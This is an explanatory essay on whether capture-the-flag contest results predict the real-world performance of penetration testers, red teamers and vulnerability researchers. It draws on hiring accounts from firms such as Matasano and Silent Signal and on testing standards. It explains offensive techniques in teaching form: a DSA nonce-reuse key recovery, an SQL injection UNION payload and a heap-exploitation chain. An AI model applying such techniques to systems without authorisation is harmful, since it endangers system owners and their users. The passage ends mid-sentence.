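# Whether capture-the-flag skill predicts real-world performance among human security professionals

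## What capture-the-flag contests test and what penetration testers do

Capture the flag (CTF) is a hacking contest in which players recover hidden strings of text, called flags, from systems that the organisers have deliberately made vulnerable. A well-known contest has run at the DEF CON security conference since 1996. *CTF Events* (Janse van Rensburg and Baker, 2021), a survey for the European Union's cybersecurity agency, counted 879 public contests between January 2015 and early December 2020, and the number rose each year.

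*Observations From an Online Security Competition and Its Implications on Crowdsourced Security* (Cuevas, Hogan and colleagues, 2021) lists the US National Security Agency, Google and Facebook among the organisations that run CTFs to find and recruit staff. The two most relevant jobs are penetration tester and red teamer. A penetration tester looks for exploitable weaknesses in a client's systems, with permission and within a fixed time, and reports them. A red teamer simulates an intrusion with a set goal, partly to see whether the client's defenders notice. Security professionals disagree about how much a good contest record reveals about either kind of work, partly because they have different contests, jobs and claims in mind.

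### How a contest works

Most contests are jeopardy-style, with separate challenges sorted by category and scored by points. This format accounted for more than 87% of the contests that Janse van Rensburg and Baker counted. Each challenge consists of files to download, a remote server to attack, or both. Teams can take the challenges in almost any order over a day or a few days.

In a beginner's challenge, the organisers might publish the address of a server and a copy of the program running on it. The player connects, and the program asks for her name. She sees from the copy that the program reserves space for 64 characters but never checks how many it receives, so she sends 200. The extra characters overwrite neighbouring memory that holds data the program needs (a "buffer overflow"), and the program crashes. The organisers have set it to print the flag when it crashes, so a line such as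 `exampleCTF{too_long_a_name}` appears on her screen. She pastes the flag into the scoring site and gets her points immediately, without anyone reviewing her method.

Hard challenges require much more than crashing a program, which gains a real attacker little. Cuevas and colleagues describe one from the 2019 edition of picoCTF, a contest that Carnegie Mellon University runs mainly for school students but opens to everyone. The player receives a program that can release the same block of memory twice, along with a version of a standard system library that checks for this mistake. She gets past the check by overwriting a single byte so that the library gets the size of a block wrong. She then corrupts the library's list of free blocks and uses that to overwrite a pointer that the library follows whenever it frees memory, which lets her make the program run whatever she likes. Cuevas and colleagues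 judge that the hardest picoCTF problems require knowledge close to what work on real systems requires. Few players have that knowledge. Of the 18,201 teams that solved at least one of the 124 problems that year, 13 solved them all.

Five categories turn up in most jeopardy-style contests:

- web, where players attack a website, often by slipping database commands into a form field
- binary exploitation, or "pwn", where they take over a running program through its handling of memory, as in both examples above
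- reverse engineering, where they work out what a compiled program does without its source code
- cryptography, where they break a flawed cipher or a flawed implementation of a sound one
- forensics, where they recover hidden information from disk images, damaged files or recorded network traffic

Difficult events tend to focus on web, binary exploitation and reverse engineering, the categories that most closely resemble real attacks. Beginner events can include more puzzles, such as solving a maze after reading the code that generates it.

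In an attack-defence CTF, teams protect their own services while attacking those of others. The organisers give each team a server running at least one vulnerable program, and a team that finds the flaw can patch its own copy and exploit everyone else's. Teams typically earn points at regular intervals, such as every minute, and only while their services stay up, so they cannot protect themselves by switching everything off. Janse van Rensburg and Baker, both experienced players and organisers, consider this format a very practical model of real security work and jeopardy contests more artificial, but they did not test this opinion. Attack-defence contests make up only about 5% of online CTFs, where most people play, compared with nearly a quarter of those held in person.

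People usually compete in teams, which makes results harder to interpret. Cuevas and colleagues held group interviews with 17 of the 25 members of picoCTF's five best teams and found that the teams divided the work by speciality, with one member handling cryptography, another reverse engineering, and so on. A team can therefore place highly by combining narrow experts, none of whom could have done so alone. The same players used past contest results to choose teammates, but because those results usually exist only for whole teams, they also had to rely on word of mouth and the solutions that individuals publish afterwards.

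The ranking applicants are most likely to cite comes from CTFtime, a community website that lists contests and rates teams each year. Only a team's ten best results count towards its rating. Each contest has a weight from 0 to 100, based on factors such as its tasks, organisation and public votes. Janse van Rensburg and Baker found that most events had weights near 25, while DEF CON and a few others were above 90.

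Within a contest, final place matters as well as points. In the results of LA CTF, a contest with 1,074 teams, CTFtime (2024) gave the winner 49.86 rating points, the runner-up 34.81 and the third team 30.64. All three figures fit a simple rule:

rating points = weight × (team's points ÷ winner's points + 1 ÷ place)

with a weight of 24.93. The runner-up had beaten the third team by 17,090 contest points to 17,080, a margin of less than a tenth of one per cent, and came away with about 14% more rating points. An employer comparing two ratings can easily mistake a hair's breadth for a real difference in skill. Nor does the rating show which member of the team found the flags, or whether an AI agent (a language model that runs tools and takes many steps by itself towards a goal) found some of them.

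### A penetration test from scoping to report

Two documents outline what a penetration tester is supposed to do. *The Penetration Testing Execution Standard* (PTES), written by working testers, divides the job into seven parts: first contact with the client, intelligence gathering, threat modelling, vulnerability research, exploitation, post-exploitation and reporting. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) publishes the *Assured CHECK Scheme Standard* (2024), which binds the firms in its CHECK scheme. According to the NCSC's *CHECK penetration testing*, the scheme serves central government, public bodies and critical national infrastructure.

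Suppose a city council wants a test of the website where residents apply for housing. The work starts with a meeting. Under the CHECK rules, the people who own the risk describe their concerns, technical staff explain where the council's systems begin and end, and the test's team leader proposes what to examine. The two sides agree on the threats to consider and a realistic amount of time. If the council asks for a test that wouldn't be useful, perhaps because the site is only half built, the firm has to say so and suggest an alternative.

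Much of this stage is legal and commercial. PTES's *Pre-engagement Interactions* tells testers to confirm that the client owns every machine on the list, since breaking into somebody else's server by mistake can be a crime, and to get separate permission from any company that hosts part of the system. It also warns that a firm charging a flat $1,000 per network address will be tempted to skimp on a large business application that sits at a single address. The firm and the client also settle the rules of engagement, which NIST (2008), the US standards institute, describes as detailed guidelines and constraints established before a test begins.

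The next part of the work resembles a CTF. The testers map the network, find out which services run on it, look for vulnerabilities, exploit them and see what else they can reach with that access. In a web test like the council's, they log in as different kinds of user, because a page may be safe for a resident but unsafe for a clerk.

The CHECK rules require the firm to test for all obvious potential vulnerabilities within the agreed scope, rather than stop at the first way in, and to give priority to the areas of greatest risk. The firm may use automated scanners but must interpret their results. The testers must not deliberately damage the system, and they stay in touch with the client throughout. If the council considers an old database too fragile to attack, the testers instead check its version and patch numbers against known flaws. Afterwards, they remove whatever they left behind,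 as far as possible.

The client keeps the report, which opens with a summary for non-technical readers. The NCSC wants the rest organised so that the client can plan its repairs. The testers confirm each vulnerability wherever they can and rate it high, medium, low or informational. The rating takes into account the flaw's technical severity, the harm that exploiting it would do to the client, and any other defences in the way, so the same flaw can deserve different ratings in different places. Every finding needs a remedy, and a second-best remedy if the client cannot apply the full one soon. PTES's *Reporting* also asks for root causes. If one machine is missing a security update, for example, the root cause is a fault in how the organisation handles updates.

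Both documents set out what testers should do, which may differ from what they do in practice. Research on actual practice is limited and recent. *Understanding Hackers' Work* (2023) was, to its authors' knowledge, the first study of how offensive security professionals carry out their assignments.

### Red teaming and vulnerability research

A penetration test often examines one system in isolation, while a red team tries to reach a particular goal by any agreed route through the organisation's people, processes and technology. The clearest rules for red team exercises come from finance, where the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) governs them at large banks, insurers and other financial firms. It calls them "threat-led penetration testing" but distinguishes them sharply from conventional penetration tests.

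Under these rules the testers attack live systems, and only a small control group inside the firm knows about the test. A separate company first gathers intelligence on who might attack the firm and how, which typically takes about four weeks. The active phase then lasts at least twelve weeks. The regulation uses the word "flags" for key objectives in the systems behind the firm's critical functions, but nobody has planted a flaw to make these flags reachable. Testers who get stuck may receive a "leg-up", such as access to an internal network, so that the exercise can continue and the firm can learn about the later stages of an attack.

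The defenders' side of the exercise matters as much as the attackers'. The European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) treats these tests as a check on protection, detection and response, and rules out a pass or fail result. Afterwards, attackers and defenders replay the attack together, so a red team that reached every flag but could not explain its route would have done much of the job badly.

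Vulnerability research is the search for unknown flaws in real, often widely used, software. There may be no client, scope meeting or deadline, and the result is a new flaw with evidence that it can be exploited. Many researchers sell their findings through bug bounty programmes, in which companies pay outsiders for reports. Cuevas and colleagues note that a researcher can spend weeks on a bug and earn nothing because someone else reported it first, and that 30–40% of submissions are duplicates. Some contests closely resemble this work. At Pwn2Own, competitors attack real products using undisclosed flaws, for prizes that Janse van Rensburg and Baker put at up to $80,000.

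"Real-world performance" means something different in each line of work. For a penetration tester, it mainly means being thorough within the scope, reporting correct findings and writing a report that the client can act on. For a red teamer, it means imitating a plausible attacker for months without causing damage, and teaching the defenders something. For a vulnerability researcher, it means finding new and serious flaws. A contest record might predict performance well for vulnerability researchers and poorly for penetration testers, so it is hard to settle whether contest skill predicts performance without specifying the job.

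### What it would mean for a CTF record to predict performance

Article 7 of the Commission's regulation calls for a manager with at least five years' experience in penetration testing and red teaming, two more testers with at least two years each, and five references from earlier assignments. The NCSC's scheme calls for a professional title from the UK Cyber Security Council and, for team leaders, a record of satisfactory work with customers. Neither list includes contest results, though an employer may still use them to decide whom to interview. They would then be a hiring signal, which is anything in a candidate's record that an employer takes as evidence of future performance.

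To test whether capture-the-flag (CTF) skill predicts job performance, researchers need a measure of that performance, such as a supervisor's rating or an experienced reviewer's marks for a set of reports. Penetration testers' performance is hard to measure because nobody has a complete list of the flaws in a client's website, whereas CTF organisers know where every intended flaw is. A report with only three findings may mean that the site is secure or that the tester was careless.

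Correlation, written r, is a number from −1 to 1 that shows how closely two measures rise and fall together. At 1, one rises steadily as the other rises, at 0 there is no straight-line relation, and at −1 one falls steadily as the other rises. In an invented example, an employer recorded how many CTF challenges five testers had solved before it hired them and rated their work a year later.

| Tester | Challenges solved before hiring | Job rating a year later (1–5) |
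|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 |
| B | 20 | 3 |
| C | 30 | 1 |
| D | 40 | 5 |
| E | 50 | 4 |

The testers average 30 challenges and a rating of 3. The calculation multiplies each tester's distance from the average on one measure by their distance on the other. Tester A is 20 below average on challenges and 1 below on rating, which gives 20. Testers D and E also give 20 each, and B and C give 0, so the total is 60. If the ratings had risen steadily with the challenges, from 1 for A to 5 for E, the total would have been 100. The correlation is 60 divided by 100, or 0.6.

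A test's predictive validity is the correlation between its scores and a later measure of job performance, as in this example. A value of 0.6 would be useful to an employer but would leave a lot of uncertainty. Hiring D and E would have worked out well, but C solved more challenges than A or B and did the worst work of the five. Five people are also far too few for a reliable correlation, and the result depends on which people are included. An employer who had hired only D and E would see the better player doing slightly worse work. This is an extreme case of range restriction, the distortion that can arise when a study covers only people with similar scores. Nobody appears to have published a predictive validity for CTF scores in security jobs.

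People who say that CTFs "work" as a hiring signal may be making any of three claims. The first is that CTF players do well at the job. Testing this requires comparing players with people who have never played, using the same measure of job performance. The claim could be true simply because people who spend their weekends on hacking contests care about security. In that case, an employer would learn something from knowing that a candidate plays, but little more from the candidate's scores.

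Another claim is that better players do better work than weaker players. Predictive validity concerns this claim, which must be true to justify an employer's preference for a team ranked 20th over one ranked 200th. It could be false even if players as a group make excellent testers, for instance if they learn everything useful in their first year of play and only specialise after that. The players whom Cuevas and colleagues interviewed had good reason to choose teammates by past results, but they were using those results to predict performance in other contests rather than at work.

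The remaining claim is that playing in contests trains people to do the job better. The best evidence would come from assigning some people to play and others to spend the same hours differently, then comparing their work. If the claim is true, a firm has grounds for paying its staff to enter contests. But it would not necessarily have grounds for hiring by contest rank, because practice might help weak players most and narrow the gap between them and strong players.

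There are three main views on how an employer should read a CTF record. Some people think success in contests indicates a good penetration tester, because finding and exploiting flaws is the hardest and most central part of the job and contests require doing it under pressure. Others think contests test a different skill, because the challenges are built to be solved and leave out most of what a client pays for. A third group thinks a CTF record helps in choosing beginners, who have little else to show, but loses its value once a candidate has real work to show.

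## The case that CTF success marks a good penetration tester

John Strand owns Black Hills Information Security, which sells penetration tests. He has said that when an applicant claims to be a champion of NetWars, a hacking tournament, the résumé "goes to the top of the list". Marketplace quoted him in *Hacking competitions burnish cybersecurity resume*, a report on the tournament's championship, where about 200 people competed by reproducing real attacks. A competitor who worked for the security firm CrowdStrike said criminals had been exploiting the same vulnerabilities.

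When Trail of Bits (2014) launched a free course for CTF players, Dan Guido, who runs the security firm, said that the contests can test and improve almost every skill that security professionals rely on. Battelle's *Looking for a Job in Cyber*, a recruitment page from an American research organisation, advises applicants to list CTFs on their résumés and says that their interviewers will be players too. In Bishop Fox's *Capture the Flag to Advance Your Hacking Skills*, an employee of that penetration-testing firm says that security companies count CTFs as experience.

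None of these employers gave figures on how CTF players performed once hired. Strand was describing whose application he reads first, and Guido was promoting a course. Battelle's assurance also suggests that employers may trust CTF players partly because they enjoy contests themselves and warm to applicants who share the hobby. Still, there are serious reasons to think a contest result is informative.

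### Why a contest result might carry over to the job

A penetration tester who cannot find and exploit flaws has little to report. CTF contests also require players to find and exploit flaws, usually in a system they have never seen. Cuevas and colleagues compared CTF skills with a US government catalogue of security work and argued that they directly overlap with four specialities: testing and evaluation, vulnerability assessment, exploitation analysis and digital forensics. The comparison used descriptions of skills and did not test whether people who do well in contests also do well at work.

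Some testers also find that the job feels like a contest. In *Starfighter, Summer 2015*, Erin Ptacek (2015) described her years at Matasano, an American firm that tested software for clients. She had a new puzzle and a deadline every week, and she had to write her own test programs. She stayed there longer than in any other job. But she also had to work out what each flaw meant for the client, since a vulnerability that was severe in online banking might be minor in a customer database.

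CTF results also appeal to employers because applicants can't easily talk their way to a good one. An applicant can rehearse interview answers, but in a CTF they either capture the flag or they don't. Erin Ptacek, her Matasano colleague Thomas Ptacek and the software entrepreneur Patrick McKenzie founded Starfighter on this idea. The company planned to run free CTFs and earn recruiters' commissions by introducing the best players to employers. In Kalzumeus' *Announcing Starfighter* (2015), McKenzie argued that the only way to game such an assessment would be to have the skill the employer wanted.

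Players can copy solutions or get help from a friend, so a contest result is most convincing when the employer can question the player about it. The testing firm Control Gap explains in *Our Offensive Security Hiring Process* that it avoids Hack The Box, a popular library of practice machines, partly because most of the solutions are public. In *The Hiring Post* (2015), a Hacker News discussion thread, an employer who had set a take-home programming task reported that half the candidates cheated, which became clear when they struggled to explain the code in person.

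Contests may also reveal persistence. Federal News Network's *NSA dares students to break the cyber code, and then recruits them* describes Adam Merrill, a computer science student who entered the 2018 Codebreaker Challenge, an annual contest run by the US National Security Agency (NSA). He spent about 80 hours on it over three or four months, a third to a half of them reading about unfamiliar subjects such as blockchains. His approach to the sixth of the eight tasks failed. Later, while explaining it to a friend, he noticed one small detail he had missed, and he went on to be one of only about 20 finishers among more than 2,600 participants. Few interviews could show an employer as much about how someone handles being stuck, although the result also depends on having 80 hours to spare.

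Finally, contests can find people whom employers would otherwise overlook. Jeff McJunkin looked after computers for the small city of Central Point, Oregon, when he started playing NetWars, a contest from the SANS Institute, a training organisation. He won the competition, and the organisers hired him to run it. Alan Paller, who directed SANS, told Marketplace that recruiters could not just go to computer science programmes at the best colleges. He wanted people who like taking things apart and care less about putting them back together.

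### Hiring by challenge at Matasano

The most detailed evidence for this view comes from Matasano, where Thomas Ptacek took over recruiting. In *The Hiring Post* (2015), he argued that job interviews reward people who talk well about technical work, many of whom cannot do it. His firm came to rely almost completely on work-sample tests, in which candidates do part of the job.

For one test, Matasano's staff wrote a small electronic trading system and asked candidates to find its flaws. The system used a message format the firm had invented, so no existing tool could read it. Candidates had to capture the raw messages, work out their structure and write programs to attack the system. The test took a few hours to build, and Ptacek wrote that it "out-predicts any interview we've ever done".

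Matasano also attracted candidates through Cryptopals, a series of cryptography problems it sent by email. McKenzie explained in the 2015 talk *Hiring at Scale* that people who solved all seven sets received an invitation to discuss a job instead of an eighth set. The early problems took a qualified programmer a few minutes, while a later one used a mistake that had broken the PlayStation 3's security.

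The mistake concerns digital signatures, which prove that a message came from the holder of a secret key. In the scheme called DSA, the signing software picks a new secret number, k, for each message. It then publishes two numbers, r and s, which satisfy

s × k = h + r × x

Here x is the secret key and h is a number that anyone can compute from the message. (All the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a fixed prime number.) An attacker knows s, h and r, but one equation is not enough to find both k and x. If the software uses the same k for two messages, r stays the same too, and subtracting one equation from the other removes x:

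(s₁ − s₂) × k = h₁ − h₂

The attacker solves this for k, then substitutes k into either original equation to get the secret key. Someone who has worked through the problem can carry out an attack that Matasano's clients had reason to fear.

The results surprised the firm. According to McKenzie, one high-school chemistry teacher beat the challenges using Microsoft Excel. Ptacek described a recruit called Alex, whose background gave no hint of unusual talent. A few months after joining, Alex read a paper on a much harder version of the attack, in which the values of k never repeat but are slightly less random than they should be. He had a working exploit two days later, although each trial run took four to six hours.

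McKenzie said that Matasano hired about 30 people through Cryptopals in a year, and that none of them quit or lost their jobs in the next three. He was relaying his co-founders' account, since he had never worked there and, as he told the audience, had never hired anybody. Ptacek said in the Hacker News thread that Matasano had lost none of the people hired during the more than two years he ran recruiting, and that "all of them worked out". As far as he knew, no face-to-face interview had ever overridden a very good test score.

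In the same thread, Ptacek wrote that somebody who can implement an attack as hard as Alex's also does very well at every other part of a software security job. Much of the argument depends on this claim. If he is right, it matters little that contests leave out scoping and reporting, because people who excel at exploitation will usually manage those too.

Silent Signal's *Story of a Pentester Recruitment 2025* (2025) offers some support. The firm, which has about 20 people, hired 14 penetration testers in nine years through a single challenge, a deliberately vulnerable website. Candidates chose a 72-hour window, looked for as many flaws as they could and wrote a report as if for a client. The founders noticed that better-organised reports strongly tended to contain more complete findings, so skill at finding flaws seemed to go with skill at reporting them. But in interviews, the vast majority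 of candidates rated the severity of flaws by gut feeling, and even some senior people struggled to explain what a flaw would mean for the business.

Silent Signal's challenge also exposed weaknesses in candidates with credentials. One task was to access a table of usernames and passwords. The site rejected any request that named the table in the usual place, but candidates could get around this by putting the name in a different part of the database command. Of those who submitted reports and held the OSCP, a well-known certificate for penetration testers, two thirds failed to get that far. Supporters of hiring by challenge can fairly cite this as proof that paper qualifications are not enough. However, the OSCP is itself a practical exam in which candidates break into machines against the clock. Passing one hacking test evidently did not ensure success in another, which is a reason to doubt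 that a contest result measures general skill.

A good score on an employer's own test also differs from a good CTF record. Matasano's candidates worked alone, at home and whenever they liked, with technical support from the firm. Staff scored everyone against the same list of criteria, which McKenzie said had a hundred items. CTFs, by contrast, reward speed and usually rank whole teams. Ptacek thought employers learned nothing useful from seeing how clever candidates were under pressure. McKenzie warned companies against treating Cryptopals as a test and recommended using it only to decide whom to invite into the formal hiring process.

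After Matasano, Ptacek worked at the security firm Latacora, where he helped design a hiring test that was closer to the job. Candidates received login details for a cloud system and returned a list of vulnerabilities in the application and its network. Ptacek called it a short penetration test and thought it was better than Matasano's tests. His experience is good evidence for hiring people by testing their hacking, but much weaker evidence for hiring them by their public CTF rankings.

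### Contests that agencies and companies run

Some employers build the contest themselves, which lets them choose problems that resemble their own work. The NSA has run its Codebreaker Challenge for students since 2013. In the 2025–26 edition, players helped to defend military networks against an intruder. IUP's *NSA is always recruiting bright, determined individuals to help protect our country!* (2025), which advertised that edition to students, listed the skills as reverse engineering, vulnerability research and exploitation, cryptanalysis, forensics and programming. NSA (2023) said that each of the nine tasks in an earlier edition reflected technical analysis that its staff do every day. More than 4,600 people from 447 institutions had taken part the year before.

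The agency uses the contest to recruit. Its officials told Federal News Network that they contact every student who solves the whole challenge to discuss internships or full-time work. One new employee said that taking part had settled her decision to join. According to Dark Reading's *NSA Talks Codebreaker Challenge Success, Influence on Education*, the challenge also led more students to apply. These reports suggest that the contest attracts people, but it could do that very well without identifying the best future analysts. An analyst's job also differs from that of a penetration tester who works for clients.

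Google's contest is weaker evidence than its reputation suggests. Google (2017) said the challenges show the public the kinds of problems its security team works on every day. Of the 2,400 teams that competed in 2016, 900 solved at least one challenge. *Google's ESCAL8 conference* (Hupa and Keller, 2024) describes a final in Tokyo held the same week as a student workshop and a hunt for flaws in Google's products. The hunt produced 54 reports and more than $100,000 in rewards. Hupa and Keller mentioned securing talent for the industry, but did not say that Google hires people for their contest results.

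Facebook offers a more direct example. *You Can Now Play Capture the Flag Through Facebook* (Hackett, 2016) quotes a company post in which Gulshan Singh describes joining Facebook's security team after playing CTFs in college. Singh found security interviews "a lot like CTF challenges", which made it easier to show his skills, and he felt that he had made an impact from his first day. The resemblance he describes explains why players get hired, but such interviews will favour them whether or not the job also resembles a CTF. Only his comment about impact concerns the work, and it is his assessment of his own performance.

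### From contests to vulnerability research

The argument is most convincing for vulnerability researchers, especially those who write exploits. Like contest players, they write programs that make other software do something its makers never intended. Battelle expects a vulnerability researcher to find bugs quickly, understand them and, where possible, use them to take control of a program or leak information from it. Players do exactly this in hard binary exploitation challenges. Battelle admits that contest problems are "often silly and contrived" but considers the lessons directly applicable to this kind of research.

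Some CTF challenges are based on flaws found in real products. Microcorruption, a CTF that Matasano built with the payments company Square, asks players to open a series of electronic locks by exploiting the code that runs them. Quigley announced it for Square in *Capture The Flag* and invited anyone who wanted to do such work "for real" to get in touch. In *Check out our new Microcorruption challenges!*, Fernick (2022) announced new levels that reproduce types of vulnerability that NCC Group, the security company that had bought Matasano, had found in real products. Players can study these flaws without wiring up the hardware or taking apart a large system, so they still practice exploitation but skip much of the search for flaws.

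Several strong players have gone on to do research of this kind. kabir.au's *The CTF scene is dead* (2026), a post by an Australian who competed at the top level until the end of 2025, describes members of his local team, Emu Exploit, who do very well in bug bounty programmes, compete at Pwn2Own and speak at conferences such as Black Hat. Their success is hard to attribute to puzzle-solving skill alone, because the flaws in commercial products are not planted for competitors to find. But the post gives no names or results for individual members, and kabir.au does not regard CTFs themselves as research, since the discoveries happen elsewhere. He also thinks that AI is making contest results less meaningful for recruitment.

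David Wong's career is easier to follow. He wrote about the game in *MicroCorruption* (Wong, 2014) while he was a student, after coming across it on a university course. He later became a security consultant in NCC Group's cryptography practice, led security for Facebook's digital currency project, wrote a book on cryptography and co-founded a security company. His career fits the argument well, but he was already studying the subject when he played, and he might have done the same work without the game.

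Contests can lead to different kinds of jobs. Wong went into specialist consulting, Singh joined a company's own security team, and McJunkin's win earned him a job running the contest. Their stories don't show how well they tested a client's systems or explained the findings.

### What success stories leave out

Suppose a firm employs 100 penetration testers, of whom 40 were strong CTF players and 60 never played. If 30 of the players and 45 of the others are good at the job, the firm can tell 30 true stories about CTF players who became good testers. But three quarters of each group are good, so knowing that somebody played would not have helped the firm predict whether they would be good at the job. To find this out, the firm would have to count the ten players who did poorly and the 45 good testers who never played, and articles about contests tend not to mention either group.

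A related mistake is to assume that a game identifies good workers because good workers excel at it. In Coding Horror's *Here's The Programming Game You Never Asked For*, Jeff Atwood, a founder of the programming site Stack Overflow, praised Starfighter's plans, writing that the best programmers he had known excelled at exactly the kind of live troubleshooting its game would simulate. But even if every excellent programmer is good at such games, many mediocre programmers may be good at them too, and an employer reading a contest record needs to know how common those people are.

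Matasano's record has the same gap, because the firm mostly hired people who did well on its tests and never saw how the others would have worked out. *The Hiring Post* describes two partial safeguards. The firm also tested candidates it was already sure it would hire, which showed how good people scored but not whether weak ones would score lower. It also dropped tests that did not "predict". In Ptacek's example, the firm dropped an exercise in writing a bug-finding tool because staff learned almost nothing from reading the answers. That is a sensible reason to drop a test, but it is not evidence of how well the candidates later worked.

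Defenders can answer part of this objection. Good testers who never played count against requiring a CTF record, but Strand only moved champions up his list. He could be right about them and still hire plenty of people who had never entered a contest. To be worth using, a contest record only has to add something to résumés and interviews, which Ptacek and McKenzie considered very poor guides. Research on hiring in other occupations also gives some support to work-sample tests.

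Matasano's results are also unlikely to be luck. If a fifth of its plausible applicants had been unsuited to the job and its tests had been worthless, the chance of hiring 30 suitable people in a row would have been 0.8^30, or about one in 800. The one-fifth figure is a guess, and staying in a job is weak evidence of being suited to it. People whom other firms had rejected on their résumés may also have stayed because they had fewer offers. The firm's free books, study guides and scripted interviews probably contributed to the results too. Even so, 30 suitable hires in a row suggest that some part of the process worked.

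The reply is weakest on people who hack well and then do poor work. Silent Signal came closest to finding such people. It interviewed only candidates whose reports it considered satisfactory, yet its founders concluded that the challenge had failed to screen out people with weak fundamentals. Most candidates were uneasy when asked about the same-origin policy, the rule that stops one website's code from reading another site's data in a browser. Some thought a flaw in code running in the visitor's browser would let an attacker take over the server. The founders could not rule out cheating, since the challenge had changed little over the years. They ended interviews quickly when they found gaps this serious, so nobody learned how those candidates would have done with a real client.

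## The case that CTFs test a different skill from the job

Ilia Kolochenko, who founded the Swiss testing firm High-Tech Bridge, wrote in Information Security Buzz in October 2015 that he had seen skilled CTF players do poor work for clients. Some treated paid tests as a game, he wrote, and their clients nearly sued them for attacking the wrong systems. He said he would choose an experienced tester over a CTF champion, although he would count contest experience in a candidate's favour if two were otherwise equal.

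Several people who make this argument play CTFs themselves. Mark Bayley, a penetration tester, had won a regional SANS tournament before he gave his talk *Capture the Flag != Pentest (and other Hackworthy shenanigans)* (2019), in which "!=" means "does not equal". He called contests a great way to build technical skill, but said that this does not always make someone a skilled tester. JR Johnson, who wrote Triaxiom Security's *CTF vs Real Penetration Testing*, says many of his firm's engineers play regularly. A tester who came fifth at a San Francisco contest in 2025 wrote Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026), which compares contests with professional assessments.

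These critics argue that contests leave out much of the job, so an employer can't judge from a good record how a player handles the rest. They also argue, Kolochenko most forcefully, that contests teach habits that harm clients.

### One flaw, in a contest and on a live website

Suppose a web page has a box where visitors type a reference number to check on an application. The site pastes whatever they type into a database command:

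`SELECT status FROM applications WHERE ref = '1234'`

In a CTF, the organisers have hidden a flag in another table, `secrets`. The player types `' UNION SELECT flag FROM secrets -- ` into the box. Her quotation mark ends the reference number early, `UNION` adds a second request, and the two dashes make the database ignore the rest of the line. The flag then appears where the status should be. This attack is called SQL injection, and the player's work on it ends when she pastes the flag into the scoring site.

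Now suppose a tester finds the same flaw on the city council's live housing website, where a stray quotation mark has produced an error page. Before going further, she checks that the page is in scope, since it might run on another company's server.

An error page doesn't prove there is a flaw. She enters `1234' AND '1'='1`, which is true whenever the reference number matches, and then `1234' AND '1'='2`, which is never true. If the site shows the application the first time and nothing the second time, the database is treating her text as part of the command. She has shown this using a dummy application the council set up for the test, without reading any resident's data.

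She then has to decide how much to demonstrate. The flaw might let her copy every applicant's income and medical history, but a list of table names would probably convince the council, and her firm doesn't want to be responsible for thousands of private records. She has to be even more careful with forms that change data. A condition that is always true does little harm in a search, but in an update it could overwrite every application in the database.

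She phones the council instead of waiting for the report, because anyone on the internet could use the flaw. Then she goes back to testing, since the developers probably built other commands the same way. In the report she has to explain what an attacker could do on this site and how to stop it. The proper fix is to send the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so the database never runs the text as a command. If that will take months, the council can meanwhile limit which tables the website's database account can read.

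Silent Signal found that job candidates often had trouble with these later decisions. Most of their reports offered only general advice, such as "validate all inputs". In interviews, one of the founders played the chief executive of the company that owned the test website, and the candidate had to justify the severity of a flaw that let an attacker run code in a visitor's browser. The website had no logins, so the textbook danger of an attacker taking over a visitor's logged-in session did not apply.

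### Knowing that a solution exists

A CTF player knows that a challenge has an answer, even after being stuck on it for six hours. *Modeling Penetration Testing with Reinforcement Learning Using Capture-the-Flag Challenges* (2020) points out that the flag also makes it certain whether she has found it. Clients can't promise professional testers that their systems have a way in.

In *You can CTF but can you Pentest*, a 2022 talk for newcomers at the Hackfest conference, a consultant who also builds CTF challenges warned about a "rabbit hole mentality". A tester with five days to examine a large system might spend three of them on one suspicious login page, convinced there must be a way past it, and leave most of the system untested.

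Testers who expect to find a flaw may also report one that isn't there. Silent Signal received a surprising number of reports from candidates claiming that its website was vulnerable to memory corruption, when they had only seen error codes in response to very long requests. The founders eventually rejected anyone who made this claim. In a less obvious example from Include Security, a tester reports that outsiders can read data the client meant to be public. Such mistakes waste the client's time and make the report's correct findings less believable.

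Contests do discourage guesswork in one way, because players must exploit a flaw, not just suspect it, to score points. Silent Signal did not say whether the candidates who reported imaginary flaws had played CTFs, and practice at proving their suspicions might have helped them. But players get much less practice at deciding that a system is probably sound and moving on.

### Stopping at the first way in

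Kolochenko says he saw many penetration tests in which CTF players exploited a single vulnerability and used it to reach everything else. In their reports, the players showed off source code and databases they had obtained by guessing a password or uploading a malicious file. They did not mention simple SQL injection flaws, because they assumed that taking all the confidential data would be enough to impress the client. A client who fixed only what was in such a report would still be open to attack and might wrongly feel safe.

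Johnson calls this the "get root" mentality, after the name of the account that has full control of a machine. His example is a flaw that lets an attacker knock a service offline. A CTF player would probably ignore it, since crashing the server doesn't reveal the flag. But the flaw would matter a great deal to a company that has promised its customers 99.999% availability, which allows only about five minutes offline a year.

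CTF players aren't the only testers who stop early. Bos (2025), in *Apples, Pears, and Oranges*, warned that some firms run a few automated scans, perhaps achieve "a compromise or two" and fill in a report template. He was writing for TrustedSec, which sells more thorough tests, so he had an interest in saying this. If he is right, some of what Kolochenko saw may have come from low prices or weak supervision. Kolochenko did not say how often testers who had never played CTFs also stopped early.

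Employers can also correct this habit fairly easily by giving new testers a checklist and having a colleague review their coverage. The habit matters less in red teaming, where one good route to the goal may be enough.

### Attacking systems that people rely on

In *How "real world" are CTF models like HTB?*, matthewhtbnow asked users of the practice site Hack The Box how its machines compared with paid work. One person who replied was not a tester but regularly saw testers' work. He wrote that players can restart services, guess passwords at full speed and break a machine so badly that it needs a reset, but that clients rarely accept any of this. Johnson adds that many common exploits can crash the system they attack, so testers should examine and try out each one beforehand. Kolochenko says a crash that loses a contest team a few points could cost a client millions of dollars.

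The scope of a test may also exclude the weakest machine on the network, which a CTF player would naturally attack first. Kolochenko explains that clients often know some of their systems are vulnerable and don't want to pay for a report that repeats this. They hire testers to examine the parts they believe are secure.

A firm can explain the rules on what testers may attack in an afternoon, and have a senior colleague approve risky exploits during a recruit's first months. It is harder to predict which recruits will follow those rules when they find a tempting way in. Silent Signal tested this in its hiring challenge by limiting candidates to one port on one named server and counting any attack outside those limits heavily against them. An ordinary CTF result doesn't show an employer whether a candidate would stay within such limits.

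### Getting caught

Players in a jeopardy-style contest can usually be as noisy as they like, because no defenders are looking for them. Noise may also do little harm in an ordinary penetration test, where the client's staff often know the test is happening. But in a red team engagement, a noisy attack can alert the defenders within an hour, and the client then learns little about how it would cope with a stealthy intruder.

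Kern, Steffan and colleagues (2025), in *StealthCup*, described a contest that they designed around this problem. It drew 52 people in 12 teams, nine of which came from security companies. Each team attacked its own copy of a company network that was connected to a simulated industrial plant, while four monitoring products watched for intruders. Every alert added to the team's penalty, and the lowest total won:

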